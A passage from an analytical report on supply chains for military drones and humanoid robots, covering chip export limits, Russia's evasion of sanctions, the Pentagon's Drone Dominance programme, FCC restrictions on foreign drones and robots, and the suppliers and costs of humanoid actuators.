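| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 gigabytes | 138 | 1,104 | 23% |
| H100 data-centre chip | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 330% |

The Orin NX would have to be almost eight times as fast to reach the main limit, a TPP of 4,800. The lower tests, which start at a TPP of 1,600, cover only data-centre chips, and none of these Jetsons would reach 1,600 anyway. Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor, a much larger module for robots, comes close to the main limit with a TPP of about 4,100.

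The limit was written for data centres and leaves out the computers that guide drones to their targets. Lowering it would not help much. Microsoft requires laptops in its Copilot+ range to perform at least 40 trillion operations a second on their AI processors, which gives a TPP of about 320 if these are dense 8-bit operations. A limit low enough to cover the Orin Nano would also cover many ordinary laptops, and the Rockchip chip would still be far below it.

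Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send Russia almost anything on its control list, including the lower category of chips that covers modules like Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which start at $249. Tom's Hardware writes that American export controls do not cover these modules, which is true of the limits on AI chips but not of the Russia rules. Nvidia says its modules are not available in Russia, that second-hand ones are easy to buy elsewhere, and that it cannot track products after a sale. A civilian buyer in China or Germany usually needs no licence, so the route to Russia starts with a legal purchase, much as it does for diverted AI chips.

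### What sanctions have cost Russia

Sanctions have made Western parts more expensive for Russia. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised the prices of restricted goods far more for Russian buyers than for others. Shumlianskyi also writes that getting around the sanctions complicates deliveries and raises costs, though he gives no figures. But a higher price for a few dollars' worth of chips makes little difference to a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

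The change in the Geran-2's electronics is better evidence of redesign. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes other changes in a version made by the Russian company Kupol, which replaced the Iranian engine with one of two Chinese copies of a German design, and the Iranian satellite receiver with a Russian one. CSIS attributes most of these changes to a wish to depend less on foreign parts, but Western chip sanctions cannot fully explain why Kupol replaced Iranian ones.

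Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told Militarnyi that companies had reported blocking 20 deliveries of components bound for Russia, which he considered far too few. UA.News reports that Russia tries to hide the markings on some Texas Instruments processors and Japanese motion sensors, which suggests that it fears investigators will trace them.

Payments have been a more serious obstacle. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused transfers from Russia. This slowed the trade for a time, but traders kept it going through smaller banks or intermediaries.

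Sanctions have not prevented Russia from building more drones. It began mass production of the Geran-4 in 2026 and has since used it against Ukraine in large numbers. Without sanctions, Russia might have built even more, or built them sooner, but the wreckage cannot show how many more.

### Following chips past the first buyer

Since 2024, the European Union has required exporters of sensitive goods to prohibit resale to Russia in their contracts with most foreign buyers. The clause binds the first buyer, but Vlasiuk says chips pass through three or four front companies on the way to Russia. He wants governments to prosecute the intermediaries, make manufacturers responsible for the final users of their products, and trace the money used to buy the chips.

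Holding chipmakers fully responsible for who ends up using their chips would be hard to do fairly, because they often cannot know what happens to a chip after the third sale. It might also lead them to stop supplying small firms in countries such as Malaysia, even though most of those firms have nothing to do with Russia. A narrower, more workable rule could require distributors to record who bought each batch, make their buyers do the same, and check large orders for the few dozen chips that investigators keep finding. When a chip with batch markings turned up in a drone, officials could trace its batch from buyer to buyer until a company refused to answer, then stop supplies to that company.

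Because Texas Instruments and its subsidiary made 58 per cent of the parts in Militarnyi's October list, better checks at that one company could affect more than half of them. Customs records also contain leads. Hunterbrook Media's *How Western Tech Powers Russia’s War Against Ukrainian Civilians* reports that two campaign groups analysed more than 180,000 such records and identified 141 Western companies whose products end up in Russian weapons.

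Tracing would work less well in China, where the government does not enforce Western sanctions and a trader can withhold its records. Western officials could cut off that trader's supply, but its owners can register a new company within days. Prosecutors would need help from the country where the traders operate, and Ukraine has already sent abroad 28 requests for legal assistance.

The Ukrainian government estimates that up to 30 per cent of the chips in Russian weapons may be counterfeits or unauthorised copies from Asian factories, according to Aktuálně.cz. Requirements placed on Texas Instruments or its distributors would not catch these. Tighter checks would also give Russia another reason to switch to Chinese parts in its jet drones, as it has already done in the Geran-2.

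## American drones without Chinese parts

Skydio, a Californian company that describes itself as the largest drone maker outside China, has always assembled its drones in the United States. By 2024 it had moved most of its parts supply out of China, but its batteries still came from one factory there. DIGITIMES identifies the supplier as a Dongguan subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio over sales to Taiwan and cut off its battery supply.

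Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers in *China's Sanctions on Skydio* that the company's only buyer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency. Skydio had plenty of batteries in stock and was already looking for other suppliers, but Bry did not expect any to be ready before spring 2025. Until then, each new drone would come with a single battery. He extended the warranties and software licences of customers who received fewer batteries than they had ordered.

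Rationing kept the drones shipping because it changed the arithmetic:

drones a company can ship = batteries in stock / batteries per drone

A stock of 12,000 batteries can supply 3,000 drones with four each or 12,000 drones with one each, but a drone with fewer batteries spends less time in the air. If a battery lasts 40 minutes and takes 80 minutes to recharge, a drone with three batteries can fly almost continuously, while a drone with one can fly a third of the time. According to Bry's letter, Skydio was still delivering drones after the sanctions, though customers could fly each one less. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) claims instead that the sanctions grounded the company "overnight".

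TDK's Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio, because the factory was in Dongguan, China, and had to obey Chinese officials. A year later, Beijing used the same power over Nexperia's packaging plant in the same city.

### The Pentagon's orders

In June 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up approvals for American drone manufacturers and protect their supply chain from "undue foreign influence", according to The Spokesman-Review. He also ordered the military to buy cheap American-made drones and train with them. The Pentagon responded with Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme to buy mainly small, single-use attack drones. It wants more than 200,000 of them by 2027.

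Companies compete in four rounds, called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly and score the drones. Companies with higher scores get larger orders. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* reports that the Pentagon wants to increase each round's purchases from 30,000 drones to 150,000 and cut the target price from $5,000 to about $3,000.

The first round ended in March 2026. Winners were to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The Pentagon's public tracker showed slower deliveries. The June figures below come from Breaking Defense (2026), and the August figures come from *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026).

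| 2026 | Drones ordered | Drones shipped |
|---|---|---|
| June | 20,000 | 2,960 |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440 |

The Pentagon says it ordered 30,000 drones in this round, which is more than its own tracker showed in August. Only three of the 11 winners had delivered everything by then. Roblin thinks the likely reason is a shortage of parts that comply with the rules against Chinese components, especially sensors, motors, batteries and chips. This is his inference, as the tracker doesn't list causes. At least some of the delay may have another explanation, because the only company with no recorded deliveries, Perennial Autonomy, took over the order of another winner, Napatree.

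Neros, a Californian start-up founded by drone racers, had delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July. It had specialised in mass production early and was already building drones for the Army and the Marine Corps. Its deliveries show that a company could get enough compliant parts for an order of that size, though Neros may have done so partly by reaching the suppliers first.

The second round, in late summer, tested 23 types of drone. All 11 types flown at long range reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of those in the first round had reached 10 kilometres, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports orders of 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.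 Neros's winning model can fly itself to a target the operator has chosen.

Even if the first round reaches 30,000, the two rounds together will provide only 90,000 drones, so reaching the target of 200,000 depends on the rounds planned for 2027. At full capacity, Ukraine's factories could build 200,000 first-person-view drones in about two weeks.

### What Blue UAS approval checks

The American military has a list of approved drones called Blue UAS (unmanned aircraft systems). In June 2026 the list contained 67 complete drones, and a companion catalogue covered parts from 135 companies, according to War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026). Listed drones must comply with the defence laws on Chinese suppliers and pass reviews of their cybersecurity and supply chain, according to Mondaq.

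Those laws started with the parts that handle data. In 2019, Congress banned Chinese flight controllers, radios and cameras from military drones because it feared spying and sabotage. The ban didn't cover motors or batteries, so a drone could comply and still depend on a Chinese battery factory. War on the Rocks reports that officials closed the "loophole" for motors only recently.

Approval also does not mean that the Pentagon knows where every material came from. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, a CSIS commentary, warns that the department still knows too little about the suppliers below its main contractors. Approval does not guarantee large-scale production either. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025), a thesis by three US Marines, found that the largest producer on the list could make 4,000 drones a month. Hundreds of companies outside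 the list also sell to the government, and many of them certify their own compliance.

From 2028, American defence law will also ban Chinese battery materials from military purchases. This will be harder to comply with than a rule about who assembled the battery. The American company FlightWave builds the battery packs for its Edge 130 drone in the United States, but Murata makes the cells in Japan. Those cells could contain Chinese graphite, since CSIS estimates that China processes more than 70 per cent of the graphite used in battery anodes. China also processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium.

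### The bar on new foreign models

The broadest American restriction comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. Nearly every drone has a radio, and companies cannot import or sell a new model without the FCC's authorisation. The FCC may not authorise equipment on its Covered List. Until December 2025 the list included only the products of named companies, such as Huawei.

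Congress had ordered the FCC to add the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel to its Covered List by 22 December 2025 unless security officials cleared them. The officials went further and judged that all foreign-made drones and their critical components were a risk, and the FCC added them to the list on 22 December. "Critical components" include radios, flight controllers, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors designed mainly for drones, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. Shops could still sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners could keep flying them. DJI sued the commission in February 2026.

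The listing applied to a Japanese camera just as it did to a Chinese one, and it would have blocked new models from some of the Pentagon's suppliers. On 7 January 2026 the FCC exempted products on the Blue UAS list and those that met the government's Buy American standard. Both exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but in July the FCC extended them by a year. The table shows the exemptions after that extension.

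| Exemption | Main condition | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Blue UAS | The Pentagon has approved the drone or part | 1 January 2028 |
| Buy American | Made in the United States, with more than 65% American parts by cost | 1 January 2028 |
| Conditional approval | Security officials accept the product and a plan to move production to the United States | No general end date |
| Toy drone | No more than 150 grams, with limits on height and radio links | None |

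The Buy American standard is the closest thing to a legal definition of an American-made drone. *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the minimum share of American parts rises to 75 per cent in 2029. A drone assembled in Ohio from $2,000 of parts, $1,400 of them American, would have a 70 per cent share and qualify until then. The calculation covers only the parts that go directly into the drone, so a motor made in Florida counts in full as American even if its magnets came from China.

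A drone with Japanese cells and Taiwanese circuit boards might fail this test but still qualify through the Blue UAS list, which has no minimum share of American parts. Companies also have an incentive to interpret the definition loosely. In July the FCC (2026) began proceedings to revoke two authorisations held by Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

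Tariffs add to the pressure on imports. Since 3 September 2026 the United States has charged an extra 100 per cent on drones over 25 kilograms, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations and certain parts, and 25 per cent on most other drones. From February 2027 it will also charge 25 per cent on a further group of parts. Miller (2026) writes in *White House Announces Section 232 Tariffs on Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the rate is capped at 15 per cent for products from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the European Union. The duty on a $5,000 thermal drone would therefore be $5,000 if it came from China, but at most $750 if it came from Japan.

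Companies with approved drones got a 180-day grace period, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Those that build an American factory can avoid the extra duty during construction if the Commerce Department accepts their plans.

The FCC has also proposed banning sales of older foreign models that it considers military-grade. Its definition includes drones with thermal cameras or laser scanners, so the ban would cover many that fire brigades and inspection companies use. At the end of October, The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* still described the ban as a proposal.

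### American parts, one by one

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a visual analysis of the parts in military quadcopters and China's advantages in making them. Owen West, who runs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office behind Drone Dominance, objected that it left out dozens of American companies that had started making drone parts. War on the Rocks then counted American companies that claimed compliance with the defence laws or appeared on an approved list. The last column of the table combines its findings with those of CSIS and of Gonzalez and colleagues.

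| Part | American companies | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | About 36 | Carbon-fibre plants cannot expand quickly |
| Flight controller and software | 17 | Circuit boards come largely from Taiwan |
| Radio and antennas | 17 | Amplifiers need gallium |
| Motors | 16 | Magnets come mostly from China |
| Cameras and sensors | 16 | Few factories make infrared detectors |
| Payload, such as explosives or jammers | 16 | Explosives need their own supply chain |
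| Battery | About 10 | Cells and refined materials come mostly from Asia |
| Navigation system | 6 | Specialised chips are hard to replace |

West was right that these companies exist, but their number is a poor measure of supply. Ten battery companies may all buy their cells from the same few factories in Asia. War on the Rocks counts a company once in every category it serves, relies partly on what companies say about themselves, and does not measure how much they can make.

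The Pentagon's order for 60,000 drones requires 240,000 motors if each drone has four. Unusual Machines, an American motor maker that supplies the drone company Red Cat, planned in 2025 to expand beyond 50,000 motors a year. Making that many motors for the order would take it almost five years at 50,000 a year, while the Ukrainian factory Motor-G would need about two and a half months at its August 2025 rate.

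The order needs little magnet material. CSIS estimates that a small drone motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnets, so 240,000 motors need between 1.2 and 3.6 tonnes, at most about 1 per cent of what American magnet plants made in 2025. The plants would still have to make the right sizes and grades at an acceptable price, but the quantity alone should not delay a programme of this size. The number of factories that turn magnets, wire and bearings into cheap motors is likely to be a more immediate limit.

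Cameras are harder to judge. Gonzalez and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that sensor and camera packages for a drone like Skydio's X10 come exclusively from China and Taiwan, since their thesis also discusses a thermal sensor from Teledyne FLIR, an American company, and says that Skydio designs its own lenses. CSIS writes that a handful of Western factories make some of the specialised infrared detectors, and that expanding these factories would take years. Chinese suppliers can make basic cameras in much larger numbers, which matters more for a drone that flies only once.

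The United States has a clear advantage in onboard computers. Nvidia and Qualcomm supply the processors in most of the computers on these drones, according to War on the Rocks, although factories in Asia make many of the chips and circuit boards.

### What the parts cost

Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that the parts and labour for a drone with a camera and flight time like those of Skydio's X10 would cost $9,796. Complete drones on the Blue UAS list cost between $14,000 and $56,195. A total given elsewhere in the thesis implies a price of about $40,000 for an X10, four times the estimate for parts and labour. The difference has to cover software, testing, support and profit, among other things, and the estimate uses comparable parts instead of Skydio's own. Avoiding Chinese parts is therefore only one reason the American drone costs more.

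The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 simple attack drones from Neros, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That is more than four times RUSI's figure for some Ukrainian drones with Chinese parts, although such figures often leave out labour and explosives. Flight and motor controllers that meet American rules cost more, which explains some of the gap.

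If the Pentagon spent the entire $1.1 billion budget on drones, it could buy 220,000 at $5,000 each or about 367,000 at $3,000. Larger orders can lower the price because a motor maker can spread the cost of its machines over more motors. Gonzalez and colleagues report that drone companies miss out on these savings because they struggle to order parts in bulk.

Civilian buyers face a wider price gap. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, a popular small camera drone, sells for about $760, and the nearest American alternative costs several times as much, according to The Next Web.

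### Allied suppliers

Allies fill many of the gaps in American production. Gonzalez and colleagues found that assembled circuit boards come largely from Taiwanese companies, with a few alternatives in Japan. Taiwan and South Korea also make the battery cells that some Ukrainian companies use instead of Chinese ones. CSIS recommends building up this network, with rare earths from Australia, carbon fibre from Japan and South Korea, and refined graphite and lithium from Canada.

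Taiwan is a good alternative to China for drone parts in peacetime, but relying on it is risky in a war. A Chinese blockade could stop shipments of circuit boards and battery cells just when the United States needed more drones to help defend the island. Buyers can reduce that risk by stockpiling Taiwanese parts in the United States, which is much cheaper than duplicating every factory.

The Pentagon is also buying complete drones from Ukraine. LB.ua's *F-Drones отримала від США додаткове замовлення на поставку FPV-дронів F10* (2026) reports that F-Drones delivered 2,000 of its F10 attack drones in July 2026 and then received an order for 1,320 more. The F10 was the first Ukrainian drone officially approved for export to the United States. In October the company was still waiting for Kyiv's permission to send the second batch, due by the end of November. Its chief executive said the factory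 could fill the order without delaying deliveries to Ukrainian soldiers. But if soldiers at the front ran short of drones, Kyiv would have good reason to refuse.

In late August the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted the first 2,000 F10s. Drones from Skycutter, a British-Ukrainian partnership, and from the American company ModalAI were also awaiting inspection. Roblin suggests that officials may have found problems with components or that paperwork was causing the delay.

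### Whether to buy first or ban first

Supporters of the American policy argue that guaranteed purchases and a protected market will create the missing suppliers. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, Red Cat and its motor supplier, Unusual Machines, both publicly traded, will not pay for extra capacity without firm orders, while government buyers want to see capacity before they order. Drone Dominance is supposed to break this deadlock. Its organisers designed the rounds to reveal shortages of motors, batteries and radios, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, and companies with secure suppliers are likely to win more business in later rounds.

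The FCC says more than $4 billion flowed into American drone production and related companies in the seven months after its December decision. The agency uses this figure to support its own policy, and the figure does not separate the effect of the ban from that of the Pentagon's orders. Investment also takes time to produce parts. The Defense Innovation Unit says the second-round drones were cheaper than the first and relied more on American suppliers, but its announcement gave no figures for either claim.

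Opponents fear that a ban imposed before suppliers exist will simply reduce the number of drones. If Roblin is right about the parts shortage, the slow deliveries are early evidence for this view. Motor production does not rise as soon as orders for complete drones do, so manufacturers may bid against each other for the same few motors. The FCC's bar can worsen the shortage, because civilian companies that would have bought DJI's next model now need American drones with the same scarce parts.

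The government's exemptions have limited the damage, but they make it harder to plan a factory. A company considering an American motor plant needs to know whether customers will still be able to buy exempt foreign motors in 2028. The FCC extended the exemption deadline once, five months before it expired, and could do so again. Washington has also eased limits on AI chips during negotiations over Chinese magnets, so investors have to consider that it might trade away the drone restrictions too.

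The evidence so far is better for the Pentagon's purchases than for the FCC's bar. The purchases give manufacturers revenue they can use to expand, and Neros has shown that a specialised company can deliver thousands of compliant drones. The bar creates demand but doesn't ensure that anyone can meet it. A safer policy would ban Chinese versions of each part once other factories could supply enough of it, starting with frames, which dozens of American companies already make. Batteries would come near the end, but the ban on Chinese battery materials starts in little more than a year.

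## Humanoid robots and the makers of their parts

A humanoid robot has to move its joints slowly and with great force, then stop them at an exact angle, whereas a drone's motors spin freely and push against air. The robot does this with actuators, each of which combines a motor, a gear or screw, bearings, a position sensor and a motor controller. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body, half of which turn a joint while the other half push and pull like muscles, and more small ones in its hands.

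### Inside an actuator

Electric motors work best at thousands of turns a minute, with little torque, or turning force. A robot's shoulder needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque. Holding a 10-kilogram box half a metre from the shoulder takes about 49 newton-metres (10 × 9.8 × 0.5), not counting the weight of the arm. A motor that fits in the joint might produce one newton-metre.

Many turning actuators make up the difference with a strain wave gear. A thin steel cup with teeth on the outside sits in a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. With each turn of the plug, the cup moves backwards by the difference in teeth:

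reduction = teeth on the cup / (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the gear reduces the motor's speed by a factor of 100, so a motor running at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 30. If friction reduces the torque by 30 per cent, one newton-metre at the motor becomes 70 at the joint.

Actuators that push and pull often use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers carry the load between a threaded shaft and a nut. If the shaft advances 5 millimetres per turn, one newton-metre of torque makes it push with about 1,000 newtons, enough to lift 100 kilograms.

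An encoder measures the joint's position, and the motor controller adjusts the current until the position matches the computer's command. Small errors matter because limbs are long. If the hip is off by half a degree, a foot 90 centimetres away lands 8 millimetres from its calculated position.

The gears and screws take longer to make than the motors. The rollers in a screw share the load evenly only if their threads match to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Hardening distorts the steel, so the maker has to grind the threads afterwards, including the hard-to-reach thread inside the nut. The cup in a strain wave gear bends twice with every turn of the motor, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 turns a minute, so a small flaw can grow into a crack. A new supplier needs special grinding machines, people who can run them and months of endurance tests.

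The Chinese robot maker Unitree avoids some of this work by using simpler gears and making its own motors. Its G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, went on sale in 2024 for $16,000.

### One robot's bill of materials

The parts for a typical humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports an estimate of about $55,000 for Optimus Gen 2, the version Tesla showed in 2023.

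| Part of the robot | Approximate cost | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs and related hardware | $21,000 | 38.6% | The largest actuators, force sensors |
| Hands | $9,500 | 17.2% | Small motors, gears and touch sensors |
| Everything else | $24,500 | 44.2% | Other actuators, computer, cameras, battery, frame |

The newer Optimus V3 costs more than $60,000 to make, according to Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market*. Its redesigned hands, with 22 separate movements, account for nearly a fifth of the parts cost.

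The next table lists well-known suppliers, in no particular order.

| Component | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Small motors | Maxon (Switzerland), Nidec (Japan) | Moons' Electric |
| Strain wave gears | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | Leaderdrive |
| Roller screws | Rollvis (Switzerland), Schaeffler (Germany) | Hengli, Beite |
| Bearings | NSK (Japan), Schaeffler (Germany), Timken (United States) | C&U |
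| Encoders | Heidenhain (Germany), Renishaw (Britain), Tamagawa (Japan) | Yuheng Optics |
| Complete actuators | Schaeffler (Germany) | Sanhua, Tuopu |
| Onboard computers | Nvidia, Qualcomm (United States) | Rockchip, Horizon Robotics |

China's lead is smaller in precision parts than in magnets. It makes 90 per cent of the permanent magnets in humanoids but only 40 per cent of the precision bearings and encoders, according to a McKinsey report summarised in Robohorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026). Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* says Chinese suppliers are still working to close a gap in precision. But they can draw on the country's electric-car industry, which already buys motors, bearings and power electronics in huge numbers.

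### The same robot without Chinese parts

The parts for an Optimus Gen 2 would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to an analysis that McKinsey cites. That analysis is probably by the American bank Morgan Stanley, since Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid* attributes an estimate of a nearly threefold difference to the bank.

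The comparison keeps the robot's design fixed and changes only the suppliers. Engineers who lost their Chinese suppliers would redesign joints around the parts they could get, which should lower the higher figure. The lower figure is also uncertain, because Miller reports an estimate for the same robot that is a fifth higher.

The gap also depends on how many robots the suppliers expect to equip. McKinsey writes that suppliers have little reason to build production lines for humanoid parts while demand is low, and that demand stays low while the robots are expensive. A Swiss company that grinds a few hundred roller screws for a customer has to charge far more per screw than it would for an order of a million.

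SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical industrial robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The American-built arm would still contain Chinese materials and parts, because American-made components rely heavily on them.

Tesla wants to produce Optimus for $20,000. Analysts told Luna Sun of the South China Morning Post that this could be impossible without Chinese suppliers. Even with them, the estimated parts cost is more than twice the target.

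### Who ships the robots

WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that the consultancy Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. The American makers Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500, or at most 1,500 in total, while AgiBot, a Shanghai company, shipped more than 5,100.

Three research firms have published counts for the first half of 2026. They appear in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

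| Period and research firm | World total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Omdia | about 13,000 | over 5,100 | 4,200 |
| First half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| First half of 2026, Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| First half of 2026, IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | Not given |

A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoid robots in those six months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ because some researchers include wheeled robots with a human-like upper body. All show rapid growth and a large Chinese lead. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97 per cent of shipments to Chinese makers, and Counterpoint attributes 86 per cent to the top five companies, all Chinese. IDC's figure of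 77.9 per cent for China seems to cover robots sold there, regardless of who made them.

It is less clear how much useful work the robots do. Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70 per cent of shipments were for industrial and commercial use. Counterpoint, however, expects industrial and service work to overtake entertainment, research and training-data collection only over the next five years. If Counterpoint is right, the shipments are better evidence of China's capacity to build humanoids than of their value to customers.

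### Tesla's missing magnets

In April 2025, weeks after China began requiring licences for heat-resistant magnets, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the restrictions had affected production of Optimus. Tesla had to apply for a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*. Musk said Chinese officials wanted assurances that the magnets would not go into weapons.

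Elon Musk had hoped Tesla would build about 5,000 robots that year, but Omdia put the company's shipments at no more than about 500. Magnet supply can explain only part of the shortfall, since Tesla was also redesigning the robots' hands.

Humanoid robots require only a small tonnage of magnets. At 3 kilograms per robot, a rough but common estimate, the 60,000 robots that Smart Analytics Global expects for 2026 would need 180 tonnes. The few American magnet plants alone made more than that in 2025, so Tesla's difficulty was getting the right grades and shapes from suppliers it had already approved.

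Counterpoint Research says Tesla's suppliers are expanding to support a plan for 20,000 humanoid robots a week. The whole world shipped about that many in the first half of 2026. Production at the planned rate would take more than 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year, over half of the annual capacity American plants are expected to have at the end of 2026.

### What each side could withhold

The United States leads in the computers and AI models that control humanoids. Nvidia's Jetson Thor module can run models that turn camera images and a spoken instruction into joint movements. Google, Nvidia, Figure AI and the start-up Physical Intelligence develop such models, training them on recordings of people steering robots by remote control and on simulated practice. This training uses the kind of data-centre chips that Washington restricts.

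Chinese robot factories would stay open if sales of Nvidia's modules stopped. SemiAnalysis reports that Unitree's G1 no longer contains any American components, though Unitree has also offered a research version with an Nvidia computer. Other Chinese makers could switch to Chinese processors within months, as Russia's drone makers could, though they might have to use smaller AI models. American developers have published some of their AI models for robots for anyone to download, and the US government cannot recall those copies. A shortage of training chips would do more harm, but the effects would take a year or more to appear in the robots.

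China may also narrow the American lead by using more robots. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology alliance, told Global Times that robot makers compete on data from practical use and their ability to scale. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also warned that China's open-source AI could help it gain ground in humanoids. Robots that dance at trade fairs supply little useful data, so an advantage in data depends on more of them doing real jobs.

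American robot makers would feel a Chinese cut-off much sooner. Beijing could extend its export licence requirements to actuators, as it did to drone motors in 2024. Suppose an American company builds 100 robots a month with 28 actuators each and buys 80 per cent of the actuators from China. It has two months of Chinese deliveries in stock and needs a year to approve replacements. A cut-off would deprive it of 2,240 actuators a month, or 26,880 over the year. Its stock would cover 4,480 of these, leaving it 22,400 short and unable to build 800 of the 1,200 robots it had planned.

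If the supply of parts were cut off today, humanoid robots already at work would keep running. The American economy does not yet depend on them, so the cut-off would mainly delay a young industry. The damage would grow with each factory that designs its production around humanoids.

Washington's other option is to close the American market to Chinese robots. If IDC's figure describes where robots were sold, only about a fifth went to buyers outside China, and the American share was smaller. Losing American sales would hurt Chinese makers' growth plans more than their current business.

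### American rules on foreign robots

The US communications regulator has begun to close that market. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which already barred most new models of foreign drones. The entry covers networked robots that move on the ground and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including humanoids and robot dogs. It excludes cars, medical devices and fixed industrial arms, as Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains.

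The Covered List entry for robots, unlike the one for drones, does not name components, so a company can still import a Chinese actuator separately. But foreign parts still affect whether the company can sell the finished robot. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot avoids the ban only if it meets the Buy American standard, which requires at least 65 per cent American parts by cost.

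For a robot with $50,000 of parts, more than $32,500 must therefore be American. An Optimus Gen 2 with foreign legs and hands would fall short of that share even if all its other parts were American, because they make up only 44 per cent of the cost.

Companies that fail the test can ask the Pentagon for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must submit a full bill of materials and a plan for American production. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven companies with exemptions for robots by 26 October, none of them a leading humanoid maker. The seven include Sweden's Husqvarna and South Korea's T-Robotics.

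The government's security case includes real incidents. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over Unitree robots and search for others nearby, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). In early 2026, a remote user gained access to thousands of household robots, including their cameras and maps of people's homes. But the rule depends on where a company builds a robot, and models approved before July can stay on sale. So a shop may keep selling an old model with poor security, while a well-protected new one from Japan needs an exemption.

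The FCC (2026) also says that its listing does not affect purchases by the federal government. Congress is considering separate bans on those:

- The American Security Robotics Act, which senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer announced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from China and other adversaries. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* notes exceptions for research, testing and some security work.
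- The House version of the annual defence bill, passed in July, would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran, according to VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng*.

The United States could impose tariffs on imported robots, industrial machinery and their parts. On 28 October President Trump declared that these imports threaten national security. He imposed no new duties but ordered trade talks, with a report due around 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* reports that the inquiry behind the decision also covered machine tools. A tariff on machine tools could work against its purpose, because American companies would need imported grinding machines to start making their own gears and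 screws.

### Military trials

Armies have mostly tested four-legged robots. American air bases have used robot dogs from Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, for patrols, and the US Army took one with a rifle on its back to Saudi Arabia for tests in 2024. That year Chinese soldiers showed a similar armed robot during an exercise with Cambodia. Ukrainian units have tried using small robot dogs to look into trenches and buildings. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog made by Unitree. American lawmakers now want the Pentagon to list Unitree as working with China's military, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military.

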